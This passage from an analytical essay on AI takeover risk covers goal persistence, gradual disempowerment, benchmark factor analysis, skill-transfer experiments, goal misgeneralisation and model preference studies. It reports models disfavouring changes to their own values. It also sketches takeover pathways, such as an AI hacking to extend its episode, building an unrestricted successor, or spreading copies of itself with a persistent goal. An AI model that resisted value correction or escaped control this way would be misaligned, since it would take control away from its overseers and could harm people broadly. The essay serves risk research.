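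Carlsmith's argument still requires some consistency. A system that switched objectives between the steps of a plan could not carry it out, so its preferences must be stable in the situations where it seeks power. The argument also requires some persistence, since people are not permanently disempowered if a system gives up its power the next day. But Carlsmith counts the power-seeking of many systems together, so no single system has to sustain the whole effort. If the systems' goals lasted only briefly, the argument would need another reason why people could not regain control between attempts.

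### A goal held for one task

A goal that lasts for one task can still give an agent reason to seek power. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even innocuous goals can do this. The agent still needs to be consistent enough to finish the task, with capabilities as broad as the task demands.

Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's knowledge to one domain, limiting the actions it can take, and letting it plan only over a short period. Restricting its knowledge narrows its competence, and a short planning period limits how long it can pursue any goal. These precautions therefore work by removing the properties that the argument needs. They also make the agent less useful for the large projects where power would help most.

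A time limit may not hold against a capable agent. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* pointed out that an AI that can hack computers can extend its episode indefinitely. It could also spend the first half of the episode building a second AI that has no time limit, and the harm would then outlast the first agent's temporary goal.

### Gradual loss of influence to many systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI systems coordinate to seize power. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, according to the paper. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and payments for labour are about 60%. People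 can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas provide it, and because the buyers earn money doing work that others need.

If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to companies that replaced them. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier.

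People might not notice the loss at first. If their total income grew by 2% a year while the economy grew by 10%, they would be about 80% richer after 30 years, but their share of all income would have fallen by about 90%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

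Gradual loss of control does not require a coherent agent. One system could do a company's accounts while another writes songs, and neither would need a goal that lasted beyond the job. Competition among companies and states keeps the process going. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

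The argument does require AI systems that can replace people in almost every important role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Capability that depends heavily on the setting could slow the replacement of people, because a company would have to adapt its systems to each new workplace and keep people to handle the failures. That would give people more time to respond, but companies would still have an incentive to replace them.

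### Accidents by erratic systems

An accident needs even less coherence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. In the last three, the danger may depend more on what people connect a system to than on what it pursues. For example, a scheduler that occasionally opens the wrong valve can kill people even if their deaths serve none of its goals.

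Rare faults become common at scale. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 1 of every 10,000 settings, and its users run it 10 million times in settings drawn at random. The expected number of harmful runs is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000.

Developers could easily miss this fault. If they tested the model in 1,000 random settings, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful run, or (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000.

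The harm also depends on whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose 50 ports each use an AI scheduler that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 ports stop on a given day is 1 in 10^100. If every port uses the same model and the same unusual input disables it everywhere, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a worldwide stoppage is a realistic risk only in the second. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can be correlated in this way when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. They also stress that a disaster becomes existential only if it spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people cannot recover, and that each step needs its own evidence.

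A thousand harmful runs do not add up to a takeover if nothing connects them. One might delete a database, another might steal money and a third might insult a customer, but the stolen money would not help the later runs. Each incident also gives people a chance to find the fault, and Carlsmith notes that people can contain harm more easily when the system causing it does not resist correction.

Suppose a takeover needed only three harmful runs in a row, each building on the last. If the runs were independent, the chance of any particular sequence of three would be 1 in a trillion, and the expected number in 10 million attempts would be 0.00001. If each harmful run instead had a 90% chance of passing its aim on to the next, about 12% of the 1,000 harmful runs would lead to 20 more in succession, or roughly 120 sustained efforts. Most might still fail, but the difference between the two cases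 comes entirely from persistence, because the original fault is equally frequent in both.

A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes how a fault could persist in this way. In the commenter's example, a typo in an otherwise harmless page of text gives one copy of a model the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. That copy hacks into other computers and starts new copies with the same page, plus a note on what it has done so far. The model's goals still depend on its context, but the first copy controls the context of the others.

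## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

The argument that a single AI system could take over depends on unity of capability more than the other main risk arguments do, because that system would need many different skills. Researchers have looked for signs of this unity in models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. If models that do well at mathematics also do well at law and programming, one general ability might explain all three. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this explanation for people in 1904, after observing that those who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others.

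### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis describes many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Suppose that a large number of models take tests in mathematics, law and programming, and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. We rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. We then look for the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Because the three tests are interchangeable in this example, that combination weights them equally, and its variance is

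1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4.

This is 80% of the total. If the tests were uncorrelated, no combination would hold more than a third. In general, for *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the largest share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

Statisticians call this combination the first principal component. It includes both what the tests have in common and what is specific to each, whereas a factor in the strict sense includes only the common part. If a single factor produces all the correlation, each test must correlate with it at about 0.84, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. The factor then accounts for 70% of the total variance and 100% of the variance the tests share. The same scores can therefore yield 70%, 80% or 100%, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

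Random scores also produce factors by chance. A common safeguard is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in nearly all random datasets of the same size.

### One dominant factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied factor analysis to 591 models' scores on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Studies of newer models give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their findings are not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers models released between 2019 and 2025, using scores taken mostly from developers' own reports.

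| Study | Models with complete scores | Benchmarks | Share of total variance | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | First factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | First factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | First component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First component |

According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. For AI models, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score in one subject therefore predicts its rank in another almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second test of the same subject.

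Researchers disagree about what to call the dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac chose "artificial general ability" over "artificial general intelligence" because high scores might reflect what a model has learned rather than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### What could produce the factor

A general factor across models does not show that any one model contains a general ability. Suppose every model had separate mechanisms for mathematics, law and programming, and training with more computing power improved all three. If each score correlated with computing power at 0.84, each pair of tests would correlate at about 0.7, and the first component would again explain 80% of the variance even though the mechanisms were separate.

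In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that test scores could correlate even if nobody has a general ability. If each test draws on ten small, independent skills of equal weight, and any two tests share seven of them, the tests would correlate at 0.7. Factor analysis could also miss a real general ability if all models had it to exactly the same degree, because the method only detects differences between their scores.

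Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the general factor comes from model size, measured by the number of weights. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and allowed for the curved relationship between ability and scores, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

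However, a version that allowed for the curve but left out size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so including size was not what broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each score directly, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

Developers rarely publish the size of leading models, but release date can serve a similar purpose. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the first factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.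 A single factor still passed parallel analysis.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The general factor persisted across different samples of questions, and it grew reliably with model size even after controlling for who had submitted each model and how it had been fine-tuned. But many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

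Hardy and colleagues also found signs that skills can move in opposite directions. After accounting for general ability, they found that models tuned to follow instructions did better than others on an instruction-following test but worse on a test of informal reasoning. Because people chose how to tune each model, this correlation does not show that the tuning caused the lower reasoning scores.

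Adjusting for model size or release date can't show whether a shared mechanism produces the remaining correlation between benchmark scores. Developers with better training data or methods may improve every skill separately, and none of these studies measures all such causes.

Why a model's skills improve together may not matter much for forecasting. As long as developers keep improving many skills at once, a model that leads on most tests will probably do well on a new one. The cause matters more for prevention. If a developer removes everything about hacking from a model's training, a model whose skills come from one shared competence may still learn to hack from its general training in programming and planning. The precaution is more likely to work if the skills come from separate mechanisms. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that change the training and measure which skills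 change with it.

The general factor also reveals nothing about a model's goals, because all these benchmarks score success at tasks that somebody else has set.

### Whether the factor is weakening

The fall in the title of Krakauer's paper refers to the first component's share of the variance among models released at about the same time, not to ability. Newer models kept scoring higher on the general factor. On five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it was 64% among later models.

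Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers went beyond building larger models and began to add tools, long written reasoning and extra training in code. The evidence for this is thin. The figures of 92% and 77% each come from seven models, and the figure of 64% comes from four, which is too few for parallel analysis. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any period where the test was possible. The benchmarks could also explain some of the decline. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the test's correlation with other tests.

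Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component from the scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated, and the average correlation across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others.

But removing the component itself creates negative correlations. In the example with three tests, it leaves each score's distance from the model's own average. These distances must add up to zero, so a model above its average in mathematics must be below it on another test. With *k* equally correlated tests, every remaining correlation is −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five tests. The average correlation that Krakauer found is therefore about what a single general factor would produce without any trade-offs.

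The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and doctoral-level science remained positively correlated, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. These pairings may reflect two broad kinds of skill beneath the general factor, but a sample of 19 models is too small to be confident of that.

### How the choice of tests affects the answer

Other studies have found several factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Its tasks were more varied than those in most other studies, but it also used a looser rule for keeping factors, accepting any that explained more variance than a single average test. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, random scores would typically yield more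 than a dozen such factors.

Strict rules can keep too few factors when the sample is small. With 4,395 models, Kearns found five factors that passed parallel analysis, most of them much smaller than the first. The number of factors researchers find therefore depends on how many models they test and which rule they apply, as well as on the models' abilities.

The results also depend on which tests are used. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of the conflicting results to this, since factor analysis can recover only those abilities that a sufficiently varied set of tests measures. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models an abstract reasoning test that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard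 benchmarks. The estimate is rough because there were so few models, but a set of benchmarks with many such tests would probably have a weaker general factor.

Zhu shows that two reasonable tests can disagree on the same scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitated paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools, and Zhu asked whether these economic benchmarks measured something distinct. A structural test found no separate factor behind them. A predictive test estimated models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the differences between models, while three factors accounted for 81%.

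The two results are compatible, because a dimension can be too small to pass parallel analysis and still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the improvement does not point to a special economic skill. The improvement also depends on the prediction method, since it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall. The safest reading is that one dimension captures most of the differences between models and that the smaller differences in their profiles are real. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar conclusion, and names the pattern that remains after accounting for general capability "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

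### Unevenness within one model

Benchmark scores can show a strong general factor even when every model has large gaps in its abilities. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a programming test and 50, 40 and 30 on a test of counting objects in pictures. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and the first component explains all the variance, yet every model scores 40 points lower on counting. Factor analysis removes this gap when it subtracts each test's average score, so it cannot detect a weakness that all the models share.

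*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) looked for such weaknesses with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions that require the same skill. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

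Some fall is inevitable with 16 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of failure, only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families would have no failures. The models did much better because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

For each of the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts that Kelly and colleagues recorded. One of these models, Gemini 4 Carbon, succeeded on 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if success on one version were unrelated to success on the others. A model can therefore have a skill and still fail to use it when a picture or a sentence changes slightly, much as the relational view of capability predicts.

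This happens more often on the exam than in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Each person attempted a question only once, so the study does not show whether people are more consistent than models.

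Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different things. Among the questions they considered for the exam, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while models showed the reverse order. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that AI will be a "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses unlike ours.

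Kelly and colleagues also used the exam to experiment on individual models, which provides information that correlations between models can't. They varied how much reasoning a model could do before answering. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate rose from 55% to 98% on families of mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. This implies that the model's vision and mathematics are largely limited by different things.

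This does not rule out a shared competence behind the model's other work, since a model that plans well may still be poor at interpreting images. Haznitrama and colleagues found an example in a task where models search for tokens hidden in boxes. An older model, GPT-5, scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received a text description that added no new information. The model could do the task but had trouble reading the pictures. Such a weakness would hinder a system operating cranes by camera much more than one emptying a bank account through text commands.

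## Training experiments on skill transfer

Training experiments can help test whether a model's skills share a mechanism, which correlations between benchmark scores can't show. Researchers train a model in one domain, such as mathematics, and compare its scores in other domains, such as programming, before and after. The model's size, pretraining and developer stay the same, so apart from chance variation, any change in its programming score comes from the mathematics training. Researchers call such an improvement transfer.

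Transfer doesn't always mean that a model reasons better. The model may only have learned to finish its answers, or to put them where the grading program looks for them. This is a particular concern when the model's starting score is very low.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They compared mathematics with two other groups of tests: other reasoning, such as programming and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their transferability index for each group is

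TI = 100 × (average relative gain in that group) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. If training raises a model's mathematics scores by 50% and its programming scores by 10%, its index for programming is 20. A negative index normally means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

The results depended strongly on the training method. Of the 15 models in the main comparison, nine were trained by imitation, which means they learned to reproduce worked solutions. All nine had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning. The other six were trained by reinforcement learning, and five of them had a positive index on the same tasks.

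Because these models also differed in other ways, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. Both improved at competition mathematics, from 13% to 52% with imitation and to 56% with reinforcement learning. But the programming score fell from 30% to 22% with imitation and rose to 41% with reinforcement learning. Imitation also cut the score for following instructions from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70%.

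A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards solutions the model already produces, whereas imitation pulls its writing towards another model's. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the original model would have ranked only 14 word fragments differently in the reply from the copy trained by reinforcement learning. It would have ranked 158 differently in the reply from the copy trained by imitation, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more useful for solving a hard equation than for writing an email.

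The index is less reliable than these scores. The reinforcement-learning copy had an index of about 80 for other reasoning, but this would fall to about 15 without one planning test, on which the copy's score rose from 11% to 65%. A model can also get a high index because it learned little mathematics. A third copy, which imitated short solutions, had an index of 742 for this reason.

### An attempt to reconcile the findings

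Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated much of this experiment and added a second model. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier study. Reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps, and in each step the model attempted each of 512 problems 16 times. They trained separate copies to imitate 40,000 worked solutions. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

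| Test | Qwen: before | Reinforcement | Imitation | Gemma: before | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Doctoral-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

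Reinforcement learning again did less damage than imitation, but it no longer seemed to improve general performance reliably. Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Gemma's mathematics scores barely rose, though, so it had little new skill to transfer.

Some of the large score changes probably don't reflect changes in reasoning. Both imitation copies scored exactly 0 on a test of recognising false statements, where random guessing should do better. On the planning test that dominated Huan and colleagues' index, Qwen scored 11% before training in their study but 54% under Cheng, Huang and colleagues' procedure. After training, it scored about 65% in both. Much of the rise in the earlier study may therefore have come from how the model gave its answers.

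Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by dividing problem-solving into two stages. A model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, so its chance of success is

P(success) = Σ P(strategy) × P(correct answer | strategy).

Suppose a model uses algebra on 60% of problems and exhaustive search on the other 40%, and carries out either method correctly 80% of the time. Mathematics training then makes it use algebra on 90% of problems. Its success rate rises from 48% to 72% on problems that only algebra can solve. On problems that only search can solve, its success rate falls from 32% to 8%, even though it can search as well as before.

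In a simplified mathematical model, Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning favours every strategy that works on related training problems, while imitation favours only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. This would explain why imitation causes more forgetting. They also compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, using a language model to classify the strategies. Across 16 attempts at each question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The explanation fits the scores, but it would fit almost any mixture of gains and losses unless researchers first establish which strategies each test needs.

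### Which domains gain from others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (mostly predicting a program's output without running it) improved little unless the model trained on those domains directly.

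They suggest that pretraining had already given the models much more mathematics, code and science, which training in other domains could then bring out. Difficulty may also matter, since even within mathematics and programming, easier tests gained more from training in other domains than harder ones did. Training on mostly hard mathematics problems, rather than a full range, raised the score in competition mathematics from 16% to 22% but lowered the score on a basic programming test from 82% to 73%.

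*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) used programs that generate new problems, so a model could not succeed by remembering answers. Training a small Qwen model on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on logic raised its score on graph problems from 20% to 29%. But training on algebra barely helped with games, and the model's score on abstract visual patterns fell from 6.5% to 4.2%. The training also rewarded correct formatting, which may explain some of the improvement, especially in geometry.

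Skills can also transfer between tasks that require a series of actions. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents were trained on four kinds of simulated household task, including cleaning and heating objects, then tested on cooling objects, which they had not practised. They succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 43% for a model that was only prompted. A training method designed to encourage exploration raised the trained agents' success rate to about 81%. Heating and cooling are similar, however, so this is a modest test of how broadly skills transfer.

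Training design also affects how far skills transfer. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents do better in unfamiliar domains after training in environments that contain more information and require more complex planning. Adding irrelevant details to the training environment alone improved transfer. Poor transfer in one experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model's skills are separate, because training the same model differently might have produced more transfer.

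### New skill or better use of old skill

Reinforcement learning might teach a model something new or make it use existing abilities more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish these by letting the model attempt each problem many times. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in N independent attempts is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training Qwen on mathematics raised its average success on one set of 30 competition problems from 16% to 33%, but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 at least once and the trained model solved 25. On a puzzle called BoxNet, by contrast, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

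Even that rise doesn't prove the model learned a new skill. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. The model could already solve the problem before training, but usually not within 1,024 attempts. Similarly, 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. A strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be absent from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

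The best evidence for new skill comes from logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained on all six of their domains, including these puzzles, scored 39% on the puzzles, while comparable models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. It also still outperformed the original model when both had many attempts. Because the model had practised these puzzles, the result is evidence that models can acquire specific skills, not a general one.

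If training mainly draws out existing abilities, transfer is weaker evidence that capability is unified than it first appears. A model could have learned programming and mathematics separately during pretraining, then picked up one habit that helps with both, such as checking its work. A new general skill should also help in domains that pretraining covered poorly, but Cheng, Hao and colleagues found the least transfer there. The results best fit partly unified capability, with some shared ways of reasoning and a good deal of separate knowledge.

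Either answer can make a model's abilities harder to predict. A model may have a dangerous skill that it almost never uses until training on something unrelated makes it use that skill often. But none of these experiments removed a domain from pretraining, so they don't show whether a model that had never read about hacking would learn to hack from learning programming and planning.

### When skill carries over but the goal does not

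A model can carry its skill into a new setting and use it for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways a model can become misaligned. Two goals may lead to the same behaviour throughout training even when the reward is exactly right, as in Carlsmith's example of the maze with green arrows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may then produce an agent with either goal.

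Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small neural network to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while keys earned nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

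The agent could still find its way through a maze and open a chest. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is still capable of the intended task. One of the paper's examples is an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues turned this agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than an agent that did nothing would have.

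More varied training can reduce the problem. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been during training, and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour. But developers can do this only if they anticipate which differences between training and later use will matter.

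The running agent also had no single goal that explained all its parts. One part chose its actions, and another estimated how much reward would follow. These estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times. It did not stay where its estimated reward was highest, although both parts had learned from the same reward.

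Other small agents have been more orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek one or two objects, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with pairs of objects that were mostly new to them. They gave each object a score *s* and modelled an agent's choices as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

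For about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The training did not require this consistency, though an agent that simply preferred crosses to rings would show much of it. Agents that learned to seek one object and then another also continued to value features of the first. A goal from early training can therefore survive later training towards something else, at least in these simple networks.

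Language models can show a similar separation between skill and goal. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten examples in which it asked a user for two unknown numbers and then did a calculation. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the sum, but behaved as though it had to ask a question first. The examples in the prompt produced this tendency, so it is not evidence of a goal that lasts across prompts.

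Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a more extreme case. They taught a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model learned to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The model still had the knowledge, since only the label differed. Because the researchers built in the refusals, the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. However, narrow training can also alter a model's character without anyone planning it.

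In both the maze and the labelled questions, the agents kept their skills when the setting changed, but only the maze agent kept its behaviour. It continued collecting keys after this had stopped being useful, as an agent with a persistent but unintended goal would. The language model switched from answering to refusing as soon as the label changed. Skill transfer therefore can't be evidence that a goal persists, because a system that carries its skill into a new setting may bring the intended goal, a different one or none at all.

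## Choice experiments on model preferences

Skill transfer reveals little about what a system prefers, so researchers have studied preferences more directly. They ask language models to choose between outcomes thousands of times and check whether the answers fit a single ranking. This tests for the consistency that capable agents would have according to money-pump arguments.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

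Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether it would rather have a kayak or a horse, and it picks the kayak 73 times. A strict ranking can't represent this, because it predicts the same answer every time. Researchers therefore give each option a utility and let the gap between two utilities determine how often the model picks the option with the higher one. They can use the logistic choice rule that Brown and Young applied to their maze agents, with utilities in place of scores. If the utilities are equal, the model picks each option half the time. If they differ by 1, it picks the higher-utility option about 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, and if they differ by 3, about 95%.

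A program fits the utilities by adjusting them until they make the observed choices as probable as possible. The researcher then checks whether the fitted utilities predict choices that the program has not used. If the kayak's utility is 1 higher than the horse's, and the horse's is 1 higher than a parrot's, the model should pick the kayak over the parrot about 88% of the time. If it picks the kayak only half the time, no three utilities fit all the choices.

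A fitted gap measures how reliably a model chooses, which may differ from how much the choice matters. Someone who always takes eleven dollars over ten would get a very large gap, although the extra dollar makes little difference to them.

The logistic rule suits language models particularly well. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains that a model scores every possible next word fragment and turns the scores into probabilities by the same kind of formula. At the usual setting, if "A" scores 1 higher than "B", the model is about 2.7 times as likely to answer "A", which again means 73% against 27%. For models with public weights, researchers can read the difference in scores directly. But the formula applies to one question at a time, so it does not guarantee that a model's answers to different questions fit one ranking.

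### Utility Engineering

The best-known evidence for consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options, and averaged the results. Their choice rule resembles the logistic one but lets some options have more variable utilities than others.

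The fitted utilities predicted larger models' other choices better. Circular preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained strongly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different option labels and deliberate typing errors. They were also stable when the question followed a long passage about a software fault.

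Some of the preferences were disturbing. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did not get this figure by asking for it. For each country, they fitted a curve relating utility to the number of lives N,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. Such curves can turn a modest preference into a dramatic ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both countries, so that ten times as many lives adds 0.5 × ln(10), or about 1.15. Under the logistic rule, a model that favoured one country 76% of the time at equal numbers would then seem to trade lives at ten to one.

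Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their values had changed, as instrumental convergence would predict. However, they assigned lower utility to outcomes that gave them coercive power as well. Mazeika and colleagues add that the results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

### What a forced choice hides

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot answer "No preference". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives, testing GPT-4o on 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale included a neutral midpoint.

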